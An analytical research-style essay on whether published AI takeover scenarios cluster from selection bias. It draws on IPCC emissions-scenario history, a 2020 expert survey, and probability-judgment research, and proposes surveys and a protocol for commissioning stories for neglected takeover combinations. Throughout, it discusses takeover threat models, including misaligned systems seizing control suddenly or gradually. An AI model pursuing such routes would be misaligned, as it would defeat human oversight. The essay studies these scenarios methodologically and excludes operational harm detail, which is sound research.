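Girod found no scientific reason for having six baselines, because the future was no more uncertain in 2000 than in 1990 and research in between had, if anything, narrowed the uncertainty about what drives emissions. He also blamed the IPCC's definition of a baseline, which allowed policies that reduce emissions as a side effect, such as public research on non-fossil energy. Under a stricter definition, A1T and B1 in particular would no longer count as baselines.

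The plenary had a mixed effect on the representation of high-carbon futures. Merging A1C and A1G reduced the fossil-heavy groups within A1 from two out of four to one out of three. But expanding the recommended list from four scenarios to six added A1FI, whereas A1B alone would have represented A1 on the shorter list. Girod's evidence shows that people chose the set partly for reasons unrelated to likelihood, but not that governments caused the particular gap Schweizer and Kriegler found. That gap may come from the expert group's choice of two questions.

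### Why the two kinds of evidence are stronger together

The consistency scores show that the IPCC set neglected a carbon-intensive future that was at least coherent, and Girod's archive shows that considerations other than likelihood shaped the set. The archive makes it harder to argue that the experts knew this future was coherent and omitted it because they thought it improbable, while the scores make it harder to argue that politics affected the presentation but removed nothing plausible.

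Any errors in the two studies are also likely to have different causes. Schweizer's results would be wrong if she or her sources misjudged how one variable affects another, and Girod's would be wrong if his interviewees remembered selectively or the archive omitted private conversations. Neither problem would make the other more likely, so the two studies come closer to independent evidence than asking the same panel twice would.

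The studies used different methods but also agree about A1T, which neither set out to examine in particular. Schweizer found that the scenario is much more internally consistent if strong environmental policy is in place, and Girod found that it implicitly assumes such policy. Together, their results suggest that the set had too few carbon-intensive scenarios and too many low-emission ones for a world without climate policy.

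### What later emissions showed

Schweizer notes in her report that measured global emissions had been tracking the highest rates the IPCC considered, and says that her analysis anticipated this. But the three studies she cites appeared between 2006 and 2008, and she finished her doctorate in 2010, so whoever supplied the judgments could have known that emissions were rising fast. The match would be strong support if she had published the analysis before the measurements.

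The measurements also fit more than one explanation. Emissions near the top of the IPCC's range would be expected under A1FI, which was already in the set. Only emissions above the range would have pointed specifically to a future the set had left out. *The consistency of the IPCC SRES scenarios* compared the scenarios with more recent data and projections for population, economic output, energy use and emissions, and found them largely consistent. Less than a decade of growth is also weak evidence of which path the world will follow to 2100.

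Past long-range forecasts of American energy demand were, on average, nearly 75% higher than actual demand, according to figures Schweizer quotes. Lloyd and Schweizer attribute this partly to forecasters underestimating how widely people would adopt energy-efficient technology. IPCC writers who knew this record might reasonably have hesitated to add more carbon-intensive scenarios.

Later researchers argued about the opposite problem. *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal* (Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, 2017) examines why scenarios so often have the world going back to coal. It covers the scenario sets that followed the IPCC's 2000 report, so by then modellers were no longer neglecting coal-heavy futures. Two of the concepts involved are the ultimately recoverable resource, meaning all the coal that anyone could ever extract, and learning-by-extracting, meaning that mining becomes more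 productive as companies gain experience. If modellers overestimate either, coal will look cheaper and coal-heavy futures more natural than they are.

The same optimism could have affected the cross-impact scores. A judge who believes coal will stay cheap will score cheap fuel as promoting high carbon use, and the resulting futures will look self-reinforcing. Changing individual judgments, as Schweizer did, would not expose an error shared by many of them. The evidence therefore supports the view that selection shaped the set, but researchers still dispute how likely the neglected futures were. Of the results that could have been registered in advance for climate, this is closest to the mixture that both explanations predict.

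### Scoring the space before writing the stories

Schweizer and a colleague later applied the method to a new set of scenarios, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, before researchers had finished writing them. These pathways describe how societies might develop over this century, and researchers sort them by how hard it would be to cut emissions (mitigation) and to cope with a changing climate (adaptation).

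The two researchers first invited 74 experts to say which factors mattered most. The 25 who replied in time pointed to 13 factors, including income, population, carbon intensity, extreme poverty and quality of governance. Each factor could follow a low, medium or high trend, which gives 3¹³, or 1,594,323, combinations. Scoring how each trend in one factor influences each trend in every other factor takes 13 × 12 × 9 = 1,404 judgments. The researchers collected these from 19 experts, each of whom scored only the part in their own field. Lloyd and Schweizer report that an expert could supply 108 judgments in about an hour.

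The researchers then examined the 1,000 most consistent combinations, fewer than one in 1,500 of the total. These included all five types of pathway that the climate community wanted to write about, so none of the five was contradictory. Governance, which earlier scenario writers had treated superficially, mattered a great deal. Weak governance was associated with high difficulty in adapting, whichever of two expert panels supplied the scores. Lloyd and Schweizer attribute this discovery to questioning experts from different fields separately, since a group discussion would probably have lost it. But the researchers recruited the first panel largely from scenario meetings and lists of IPCC authors, so questioning these experts separately did not make their backgrounds independent.

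Consistency scoring produced its own cluster. Of the 1,000 combinations, 850 fell into the three types in which mitigation and adaptation are both easy, both moderate or both hard. The two mixed types shared the other 150. Anyone who picked only the highest-scoring combinations would mostly write about those three types. Kemp-Benedict, commenting on Schweizer and Kriegler's work in *Telling better stories*, says cross-impact balance would be more useful in combination with techniques that ensure a diversity of scenarios. A takeover study that used the method to choose which missing stories to commission would need such techniques too.

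### Reweighting a collection

Climate researchers also gather scenarios from many modelling teams into databases. The 2000 set gives no support for treating the share of scenarios with some feature as that feature's probability. According to the IPCC, the set's writers expected people to disagree about which storylines were more likely, so the number of scenarios under a storyline does not measure its probability.

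One partial remedy is to reweight the collection so that no single source dominates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a database holds 100 scenarios. One team contributed 60, of which 48 rely heavily on coal. Four other teams contributed 10 each, and two of each team's 10 rely heavily on coal. Coal-heavy scenarios make up 56% of the database. If each team counts equally, the share is the average of 80%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 20%, or 32%.

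The lower figure corrects for one team's productivity, but it is still not a probability. All five teams may share a mistaken assumption about the price of coal, and equal weights would not correct it. Reweighting also cannot help a cell with no scenarios, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero. For AI takeover, reweighting by author or organisation would show how much of a dense cell comes from a few prolific sources, but empty cells would need another method.

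### What carries over to AI takeover

The climate case makes it more believable that capable experts, working in good faith and under extensive review, can leave out a coherent future. This should raise the prior odds that an empty takeover cell reflects selection bias, but only modestly, because the case covers one set of scenarios and Schweizer and Kriegler developed their analysis to demonstrate a method they favoured.

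Selection bias probably runs in a different direction in AI takeover scenarios than in energy scenarios. Schweizer thinks energy scenarios miss important futures because they resemble present trends too closely, which would push writers away from extremes. Takeover stories begin with an extreme outcome, and the ones that seem neglected include slow, undramatic routes to it. If selection bias explains that neglect, the cause is more likely a taste for drama or imitation of earlier stories than too much attachment to the present.

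Climate researchers also had much better data. Population, energy use and emissions have units and annual statistics, and modelling teams could check whether a storyline's numbers were consistent. Nobody has a comparable measure of inner misalignment, or ten years of takeover data to check a scenario against. Even so, the dispute over coal remained open 17 years after the IPCC published its scenarios, which suggests that a similar dispute about AI could last a long time.

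Cross-impact balance suits takeover scenarios less well than emissions scenarios because it identifies combinations of conditions that sustain themselves. That makes sense for trends lasting a century, but a takeover is a change from one state of the world to another. In Schweizer's interpretation, a transitional scenario can score badly and still happen. An inconsistent cell is therefore weaker evidence against a takeover than against an energy scenario.

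Girod's approach would work only for some scenario sets. He could read every review comment on the IPCC drafts because the IPCC kept an open archive. The Centre for Future Generations published its reasons for dropping some combinations, so a partial version of the study is possible there. A workshop held under the Chatham House Rule leaves far less to examine. For stories by individual authors, a researcher would have to ask each author what they considered and discarded, ideally while they still remember.

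The scoring would take little work by comparison. The nine variables Clarke and Martin listed, with two values each, require 9 × 8 × 4 = 288 judgments. At the pace of the climate experts, one person could make them all in under three hours, and a computer could then score all 512 cells. It would be better to divide the judgments among specialists, as the climate researchers did.

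## Comparing the scenarios with expert probabilities

Consistency checks can rule out impossible takeover scenarios, but they don't rank the possible ones. Ranking them requires probabilities, and the obvious people to ask are those who study AI risk.

### The 2020 survey

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) summarises an August 2020 survey of researchers in AI safety and governance. Sam Clarke, one of the three who ran the survey, later co-wrote the comparison of seven takeover scenarios. They invited 135 people, some independent and the others from organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. Seventy-five (56%) replied.

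Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. They then gave probabilities for five named scenarios and for "other scenarios". The means below come from a breakdown Sammy Martin published alongside the seven-scenario comparison.

| Option | What happens | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. | 16% |
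| What failure looks like, part 2 | Several systems that training has accidentally made influence-seeking fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. | 16% |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Systems pursue easily measured goals, and people permanently lose some influence over the future. | 18% |
| War | Developments in AI lead to a war between humans that causes the catastrophe. | 26% together with misuse |
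| Misuse | People deliberately use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe. | (see war) |
| Other scenarios | Anything else. | 25% |

Clarke and colleagues reported a mean probability of 15% to 18% for each named scenario, so war and misuse together would get at least 30%. Martin's figure is probably lower because he combined respondents' answers before averaging. Clarke and colleagues' medians were lower than their means, at 10% to 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other scenarios".

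These probabilities are for how a catastrophe would happen, assuming one does. Respondents disagreed far more about whether one would happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post on the unpublished paper behind the summary, reports a median estimate of about 10% for the overall risk, with individual answers ranging from 0.1% to 100%.

Few respondents thought the five named scenarios were equally likely, although their averages look similar. An even split among six options would give each 16.7%, but an average near that figure could come from people with no opinion or from people with strong, conflicting ones. Almost all respondents (96%) gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and 64% did so for at least three. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ranged from 5% to 20%.

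Clarke and colleagues measured this disagreement by the average distance of the answers from their mean, which was between 9 and 18 percentage points depending on the scenario. It would have been about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option. With a spread of this size, the mean of 75 answers has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so the gap between 16% and 18% is too small to be meaningful.

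Respondents also had little confidence in their own estimates. On a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die), their median rating was 2.

### The scenarios nobody had written

The respondents knew the literature well, yet they gave a fifth to a quarter of the probability to "other scenarios" outside the five named ones. Some described the scenarios they had in mind. Most of these had no public write-up, and the rest had received less study than the named five. This is the most direct evidence for the selection explanation.

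The estimates for the named scenarios also suggest selection bias. Clarke and colleagues note that "Superintelligence" had received far more scrutiny than the other scenarios, yet its mean and median probabilities were similar to theirs. If respondents were right, its share of the attention reflected writers' preferences more than its likelihood.

However, the survey's design partly explains this. Clarke and colleagues chose the five named scenarios because they were the most prominent, so the "other scenarios" were bound to be less written about. The informative result is the probability respondents gave to those other scenarios.

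Some of that probability didn't belong to unwritten takeovers. Martin read the descriptions and found that at least a few respondents had explicitly described variations on the named stories. The survey also defined catastrophe very broadly, including cases where humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. When a reader asked, the survey team confirmed that the definition even covered a nuclear war with no AI takeover, if a well-aligned AI built in time would have prevented the war.

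Martin's figures give an upper limit on the share of unwritten takeovers. War and misuse are not takeovers, and removing their 26 points leaves 74, of which he gives 49 to the three takeover scenarios together and 25 to "other scenarios" (the rounded means add up to 101). The 25 points are about a third of the 74, but the true share must be lower because some of them went to variants and to outcomes without a takeover.

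The third that went to "other scenarios" has to cover every takeover the survey didn't name. In the eight-cell space, "Superintelligence" takes up two cells, like *Brain-in-a-box*, and the two parts of *What failure looks like* take up one each. These three scenarios have about 50 points between them, or 12.5 per cell. If all 25 points of "other scenarios" belonged to the remaining four cells, they would average 6.25 each. Respondents would then consider the named cells about twice as likely as the others, and a ratio of two was the dividing line between the two explanations in the earlier example.

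Adding agency and generality changes the answer, raising the ratio to 14:1. The three scenarios still take up four cells, but 28 others now share the 25 points, an average of 0.9 each. Neither ratio measures the probability of a particular cell, since respondents may have had one or two neglected takeovers in mind and given nothing to the rest. A total for "other scenarios" can show that writers have missed something, but not which empty cells are plausible.

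The options also overlapped. In part 2 of *What failure looks like*, systems may seize control during a war, so someone who pictured an AI-driven war followed by a takeover could have chosen either option. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were not fully exclusive and advise treating the results cautiously.

All the respondents belonged to the community that writes, reviews and reads these stories. They were told not to estimate the probability of any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. That rule keeps out careless guesses, but it means only people already familiar with a scenario rated it. Their specialisms also influenced their answers. Astral Codex Ten reports that people in policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, while people in technical work were somewhat more worried about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. The difference was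 about 10% versus 15%.

Familiarity with the published stories doesn't explain why respondents gave so much probability to unwritten ones. But with such a broad definition, the survey's catch-all option would get some probability whether the stories cluster because of selection or plausibility. If a result like this had a 60% chance under selection and a 40% chance under plausibility (both figures are guesses), the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, which would raise the probability of selection from 50% to 60%.

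In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Many of the stories in a corpus date from before that change, so some of the clustering around a single sudden takeover may reflect what specialists once thought likely. Clarke and colleagues note, however, that some respondents may have lowered the figure only because other catastrophes now seemed likely to come first.

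### How a list of options changes the answers

Respondents may also have given the catch-all option a lower probability than they believed it had, because people tend to underestimate what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed this in *Fault Trees*, using a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure, in this case a car not starting, into branches.

Some of their subjects were experienced mechanics. One group saw a tree with seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". They estimated how many of 100 cars that wouldn't start belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with three of the branches removed. The cases from those branches should all have moved to "all other problems", but that branch grew by only half as much as it should have. Non-mechanics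 did much worse.

Suppose the three missing branches account for 40 of the 100 cars and "all other problems" for 10. Without those branches, "all other problems" should rise to 50. If it rises by only half as much, to 30, the other 20 cars end up under the specific causes still listed.

If the 2020 respondents made the same mistake to the same degree, "other scenarios" should get 50 points instead of 25. The named options would shrink in proportion, leaving the three takeover scenarios with about 33 points. In the eight-cell space, the unnamed cells would then average 12.5 points and the named ones 8.3, so a 2:1 ratio in favour of the named cells would become 1.5:1 against them. In the 32-cell space, the ratio in favour of the named cells would fall from 14:1 to about 4.7:1. Nobody knows whether researchers judging takeovers make the same mistake as mechanics judging cars, but a correction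 of this size could reverse the verdict on a cell.

Listing more scenarios doesn't fully solve the problem, because people in the same experiments judged a branch more important when it was split into two. *Support Theory* (1994) gives a general account of this effect, in which people attach probability to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. For example, "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describes the same event as "death from an accident" but tends to receive a higher probability. Spelling out the parts of a hypothesis, which psychologists call unpacking, raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternatives lowers it.

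The 2020 survey therefore favoured some takeovers over others. It split *What failure looks like* into two options, which together received 34%, and grouped all unnamed takeovers into one. If the survey had merged those two options and listed four neglected takeovers separately, this would probably have shifted probability from the familiar takeovers to the neglected ones, even with no new evidence about AI. Any estimate for a sparse cell depends on how the survey divides the alternatives, so a fair survey has to treat dense and sparse cells alike.

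### Why a detailed story seems likelier

A catch-all option is also at a disadvantage because it contains no story. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, studied how people compare the probability of an event with that of a more detailed version of it. The detailed version cannot be more likely, since every case of "A and B" is also a case of "B". Judging it more likely is called the conjunction fallacy.

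Their best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. Feminism matches the description, so adding it makes the statement seem to fit her better even though it narrows the possibilities.

The experiments on scenarios are more relevant here. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Each participant saw only one of the two versions of each question, as did the students who answered the question about a flood.

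| Outcome alone | Average estimate | Outcome with a cause added | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The USA and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations. | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend all relations. | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30%. | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and American consumption falls by 30%. | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people. | 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people. | 3.1% |

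Adding the cause raised the estimates by a factor of 1.4 to 3.4, when it should have lowered them or left them unchanged. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but warn that relying mainly on them to judge probability "can be highly misleading". People judge an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps to be more likely than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways.

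*Brain-in-a-box* is a closely linked series of events, whereas people could lose control gradually through many different small decisions. A respondent who has read *Brain-in-a-box* can recall its details when a survey asks about a sudden takeover, even if the question is short. Frequent retelling may therefore make a scenario seem more likely.

Researchers dispute how serious the conjunction fallacy is outside the laboratory. In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2009) repeated the Linda experiments with modest payments for correct answers and found significantly fewer errors. The error rate fell sharply when people could consult one another, especially in groups of three. Charness, Karni and Levin doubt that the fallacy matters much for real economic decisions. Tversky and Kahneman also found fewer errors among people with more training in statistics.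 Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% committed the fallacy when they rated both statements about Linda side by side.

These remedies would help only partly in a takeover survey. An organiser cannot pay for correct answers, because nobody knows them. Discussion helps people notice logical errors, but a group of specialists may also persuade one another that the familiar story is likely. The remedies work best when people see the broad and narrow statements together, as in the Linda problem. The forecasters in Istanbul saw only one version each, and someone rating takeover scenarios one at a time is in the same position.

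### Which later surveys ask about mechanisms

Most surveys of AI risk ask how likely a catastrophe is, not how it would happen. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists six surveys of AI experts and two of AI safety and governance experts. It leaves out a 2022 forecasting tournament, partly because of doubts about who took part. The organisers had invited one person as an AI expert who wasn't an expert in AI. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3.9% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100.

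AI Impacts runs the largest of these surveys itself. It polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with 2,778 respondents in 2023. Newspapers reported the result as a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the survey may have leaned towards an alarmist view, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that people underrate the method because they misunderstand it. Even an accurate figure for overall risk would not help with sparse cells, because it would not distinguish a sudden takeover by one system from a gradual takeover by a hundred.

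*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is more useful for this purpose because it measures how convincing AI experts find different threat models, or accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. But an account can be convincing without being probable, and a detailed one may convince people for the reasons Tversky and Kahneman describe. The experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with basic concepts of AI safety. They may have worried less because they had missed the arguments, or avoided the arguments because they were not worried.

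| Survey | Respondents | What they judged | Does it concern mechanisms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | 75 AI safety and governance researchers, 2020 | Probabilities of five scenarios and a catch-all | Yes, but only a few named ones |
| Kilian and colleagues | 79 people in AI, government and risk research, 2022 | Likelihood of separate values, such as a fast transition | Yes, but not in combination |
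| AI Impacts | 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Chance of an extremely bad outcome | No, in the figure the press reported |
| Field | AI experts, 2025 | How convincing different threat models are | Yes, but without probabilities |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 experts, 2026 | Probability and severity of 24 risks | Partly, by kind of risk |

The newer surveys therefore can't update the 2020 result directly. In the six years since, gradual disempowerment has developed its own literature, and a list of prominent scenarios drawn up today would probably include it. Some of what respondents counted as "other" in 2020 would then fall under a named option.

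### Wording the cells

A survey meant to test the clusters should ask about cells and not about stories. Clarke and colleagues regret calling one option "Superintelligence", since Bostrom's book contains many scenarios and the title refers to only one of them. Titles also remind respondents of plots. A neutral description would state the value of each variable and stop, for example:

> Over a few months, AI capabilities rise far faster than past progress suggested. Several AI systems come to make the most important decisions about the future. Their goals are undesirable by human standards and differ from the objectives that developers trained them on.

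This is the empty cell in the eight-cell table. Changing "several AI systems" to "one AI system", and the pronouns to match, gives the inner-misaligned version of *Brain-in-a-box*. The two descriptions have the same length and number of assumptions, and neither explains how AI takes control, so any difference in the answers comes from the number of systems or from what the respondent already believes about that number.

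Respondents should estimate frequencies, as the mechanics did: "Imagine 100 worlds in which AI takes over. In how many does this happen?" According to *Support Theory*, descriptions distort frequency estimates less than probability estimates. The mechanics' answers show that asking for frequencies doesn't remove the distortion, so the survey should also measure it. A random half of the respondents would see the four familiar cells and "any other takeover", and the other half would see all eight cells. If the first group assigns an average of 20 worlds to "any other takeover" and the second assigns an average total of 40 to the four cells it combines, unpacking has doubled the estimate, and the organisers should report both figures.

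A similar split can detect the conjunction fallacy. One random half of the respondents would estimate in how many worlds several systems take over, and the other half would estimate in how many worlds this happens after sudden progress. If the narrower event gets the higher average estimate, respondents are judging how good the story sounds.

### Comparing cells in pairs

Respondents would say which of two takeovers is more likely and roughly how many times more likely, because people often find it easier to compare two things than to assign a number to one. Eight cells form 28 pairs, which would take about 14 minutes at half a minute each.

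Experts need to say both which of two cells is more likely and how many times more likely it is. If every expert thinks one cell is 1.1 times as likely as the other, they will all choose it, and an analyst who sees only the choices might conclude that the gap is enormous. The ratios show that it is small. Analysts should average the ratios with a geometric mean, so that answers of "three times as likely" and "one third as likely" cancel out. An arithmetic mean would give 1.67 and favour whichever cell came first in the pair.

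Pairwise comparison becomes impractical for larger spaces. Including agency and generality gives 32 cells and 496 pairs, which would take one respondent more than four hours to judge. If 75 respondents each judged 28 random pairs, every pair would get about four answers, far too few when opinions are as divided as they were in 2020. It would be better to compare only a few dense and sparse cells. Narrow agentic AI is an obvious candidate, since Clarke and Martin attributed its absence to neglect.

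### Respondents who don't know the stories

The survey needs the same two groups as the scoring of assumption pairs: AI risk specialists, and people with relevant knowledge who haven't read the stories. To check who belongs in which group, organisers could ask respondents to match titles to plots, and include a few invented titles to identify people who overstate their familiarity with the stories.

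If only the readers rate a cell low, the stories may have shaped their judgment, but they may also know something about AI that the others don't, and comparing the two groups cannot separate these causes. Estimates also vary with the choice of respondents. Astral Codex Ten reports that in a survey from 2012 to 2014, people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical researchers put it at around 7%.

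An experiment could separate the effect of exposure from that of expertise. Before the survey, organisers would randomly assign half of the non-readers to read a well-known takeover story and the other half to read an unrelated text of the same length. Both groups would have the same expertise on average, so a difference in their ratings would show the effect of reading the story. If reading *Brain-in-a-box* once doubles the probability that respondents give its cell, researchers who have known the story for years have probably shifted their estimates at least as much. The story should add little real information, because respondents who learn a good argument from it are right to change their minds. In a separate test, judges could read complete new stories without knowing which cells they came from.

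### Correlating the counts with the probabilities

Once the survey is complete, analysts can check whether the cells with the most stories are also the ones respondents consider likeliest. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of the same items:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of cells and *d* is the difference between a cell's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are opposite and around 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows invented results for a corpus of 30 stories, with ranks in brackets.

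| Cell | Stories | Probability, story readers | Probability, non-readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental, several, outer | 9 (1) | 24% (1) | 20% (1) |
| Sudden, one, inner | 6 (2) | 20% (2) | 9% (6) |
| Sudden, one, outer | 5 (3) | 13% (4) | 8% (7) |
| Incremental, several, inner | 4 (4) | 16% (3) | 17% (2) |
| Incremental, one, outer | 3 (5) | 10% (5) | 12% (5) |
| Sudden, several, outer | 2 (6) | 5% (7) | 7% (8) |
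| Incremental, one, inner | 1 (7) | 8% (6) | 13% (4) |
| Sudden, several, inner | 0 (8) | 4% (8) | 14% (3) |

The squared differences add up to 4 for the readers, so ρ is 1 − 24 ÷ 504, or 0.95. They add up to 74 for the non-readers, so ρ is 0.12. With only eight cells, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The readers' high correlation does little to distinguish the two explanations, because both predict it. A high correlation among the non-readers would favour plausibility, since they couldn't have learned their probabilities from the stories. A low one would favour selection only if the non-readers have real opinions. Analysts can test this by splitting the non-readers at random into two halves and correlating the halves' estimates. If the halves agree closely but neither matches the story counts, the non-readers hold a consistent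 view that the corpus doesn't reflect. If the halves disagree, the non-readers were probably guessing.

A single correlation can also hide the cell that matters most. The non-readers in the table give sudden progress with several inner-misaligned systems a 14% probability. If writers chose cells in proportion to that view, 30 stories should include about four in this cell, and the chance of finding none would be about 1%. With the readers' 4%, the chance of finding none is about 29%, and the gap needs no special explanation. Whether the gap needs explaining would therefore depend on which group is right about this cell, and a story with a working plot could give both groups something more definite to judge.

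## Commissioning scenarios for the empty combinations

In adversarial scenario generation, organisers pay or challenge people to write the best story they can for a sparse cell, and other people look for flaws in it. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, tests policies in a similar way. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) argues that many proposals for managing advanced AI fail when someone tries to write a plausible scenario in which they make the world better. The same exercise can show where a takeover story stops being plausible. If a cell is empty because such a takeover could hardly happen, capable writers should get stuck, and organisers can record where.

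### The protocol

1. Drop the cells that contradict themselves, then draw dense and sparse cells at random. Organisers who picked the cells would tend to pick those they already found promising.
2. Assign writers to cells at random, so that enthusiasts for a neglected takeover don't all end up writing about it.
3. Give every writer the same limits, for example 1,500 words, eight hours and six steps between today's world and the takeover. Writers with a dense cell must invent a new plot.
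4. Show each draft to two critics, who have two hours to find its least believable parts. The writer then revises once.
5. Have an editor put every story into the same plain style and remove names or phrases that would identify a well-known scenario.
6. Ask judges who don't know which cells the stories came from to rate each story's plausibility from 0 to 10 and name its weakest step.
7. Log every failed attempt. A writer who can't finish hands in the story so far and writes down the assumption that blocked it.

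People can write scenarios under strict time limits. At a workshop in late 2024, participants filled in a template called *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, which gave them 75 minutes to describe the creation of the first artificial general intelligence and what came after it. The instructions said that the goal was not to entertain anyone or prove a point.

Those participants described the future they thought most likely, whereas a commissioned writer has to reach a set outcome. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo criticises stories that arrange events to reach a chosen ending, since reality runs from past to future. All commissioned stories have this weakness, which is one reason to commission new stories for dense cells as well. Organisers can then compare two sets of stories written backwards under the same rules.

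Stories should contain no operational detail about causing harm. If a plot needs an engineered pathogen or a cyberattack, the writer should say what the system achieves but not how. The missing detail could make the step unconvincing, more often in some cells than in others. Organisers can tell judges to assume the step works and rate the rest of the story, but the verdict on the cell then depends on that assumption.

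To fill the empty cell with sudden progress and several inner-misaligned systems, a writer must get several systems to the same level and explain why systems with different goals don't fight until only one is left. In *Flash economy*, developers leak or share the breakthrough, and the systems agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors. Neither solution obviously depends on outer misalignment, so a writer might fill the cell by changing where the systems' goals come from.

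### Reading the results

If judges find the new stories for sparse cells as believable as those for dense cells, that favours selection bias. All the writers had the same time and rules, so a lack of believable plots no longer explains why earlier writers left the sparse cells empty.

If writers repeatedly fail at the same step, that is evidence that a cell is empty because the combination is implausible. Suppose five writers work independently on one cell, and four of them get stuck at the same one of the six steps. If each had got stuck at a random step, four or more would have got stuck at the same one only about 2% of the time. The step is probably a real obstacle, but it may be an obstacle to any takeover, so organisers should check whether writers assigned to dense cells got stuck there too.

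The writers may also share a blind spot, especially if they have read the same stories. A second round can test for this by offering a prize to anyone who gets past the step where the writers got stuck, including outside specialists who haven't read the scenarios. If they fail too, that is much stronger evidence that the combination is implausible.

Failures at different steps say little. Writers who were short of time or skill would produce the same pattern in a perfectly plausible cell.

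Organisers also have to include the unfinished stories in the comparison. Suppose 64 people write for each group, and the finished stories average 6 out of 10 in both. If 20 writers assigned sparse cells and 4 assigned dense cells don't finish, and judges give their fragments a 2, the averages become 4.75 and 5.75. Counting only the finished stories would hide this one-point difference.

### How many stories the test needs

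The number of stories needed in each group depends on the smallest difference that organisers want to detect:

*n* = 2 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations of the ratings. For a test at the usual 5% level, *z*₁ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power), *z*₂ is 0.84. A difference of half a standard deviation gives 2 × 2.8² ÷ 0.25, or about 63 stories per group. Estimating the standard deviation from the ratings raises this to 64 per group, or 128 stories in all. If ratings typically vary by two points around their average, half a standard deviation is one point on the ten-point scale.

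At eight hours each, the first drafts of 128 stories alone would take 1,024 hours. If each writer instead wrote one story for a dense cell and one for a sparse cell, in random order, organisers could compare the two directly. If the ratings of a writer's two stories had a correlation of 0.5, 34 writers and 68 stories would be enough.

A small study will often miss a real difference, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that the groups are equal. Organisers who hope to show equality should state beforehand the largest gap they would count as equal. If they choose half a standard deviation, they need about 70 stories per group for an 80% chance of confirming equality when the groups are equal.

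These figures treat every story as independent, but stories for the same cell share its strengths and weaknesses. Suppose each group has eight cells with eight stories each, and differences between cells account for 10% of the variation in ratings. The 64 stories then provide as much information as 64 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.1), or about 38, independent ones. Restoring the original power would take 14 cells per group with eight stories each. Using the same eight cells would take 36 stories per cell, or 288 per group. The seven scenarios compared earlier fill only six or seven cells, so there may not be 14 dense cells. In that case, the result would apply only to the cells tested.

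A comparison of groups also can't support a conclusion about a single cell. With eight stories in a sparse cell and 64 in the dense group, the difference in ratings is uncertain by about 0.7 standard deviations either way. For single cells, the log of failed steps will often be more informative than the ratings.

### Vivid detail, polish and skilled writing

Vivid detail can make a story seem more likely, as experiments on the conjunction fallacy showed. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, acknowledges on its page *Why did you pick this setup?* that some people find the danger much more real when they vividly imagine one path to ruin. Another page, *Resources for Part II*, points out that each choice in a scenario may seem plausible in isolation. If each of six steps has an 80% chance of following from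 the last, the chance that all six happen is only 26%.

To control for detail, every story has the same length and number of steps, and a random half of the judges see only a six-sentence outline. If the full stories score higher than their outlines, the gap shows how much the detail added. Judges should also estimate how likely each step is, given the steps before it, which makes a long chain of merely plausible events easier to notice. In their companion piece, Clarke and Martin suggest also checking how much a scenario depends on human decisions. It is less plausible if many separate decisions all have to go wrong, and more plausible if it happens whatever people choose at most points.

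Writers have also had years to refine the scenarios in dense cells. Even a new plot about one superintelligence can borrow existing arguments about how it escapes and why nobody stops it, while a writer with a sparse cell has to work these out in a day. Organisers can test this by giving a random third of the writers in both groups three times as long. If the gap in ratings shrinks with more time, lack of polish explains part of it. If the gap stays the same, the sparse cells probably have a deeper problem than lack of polish.

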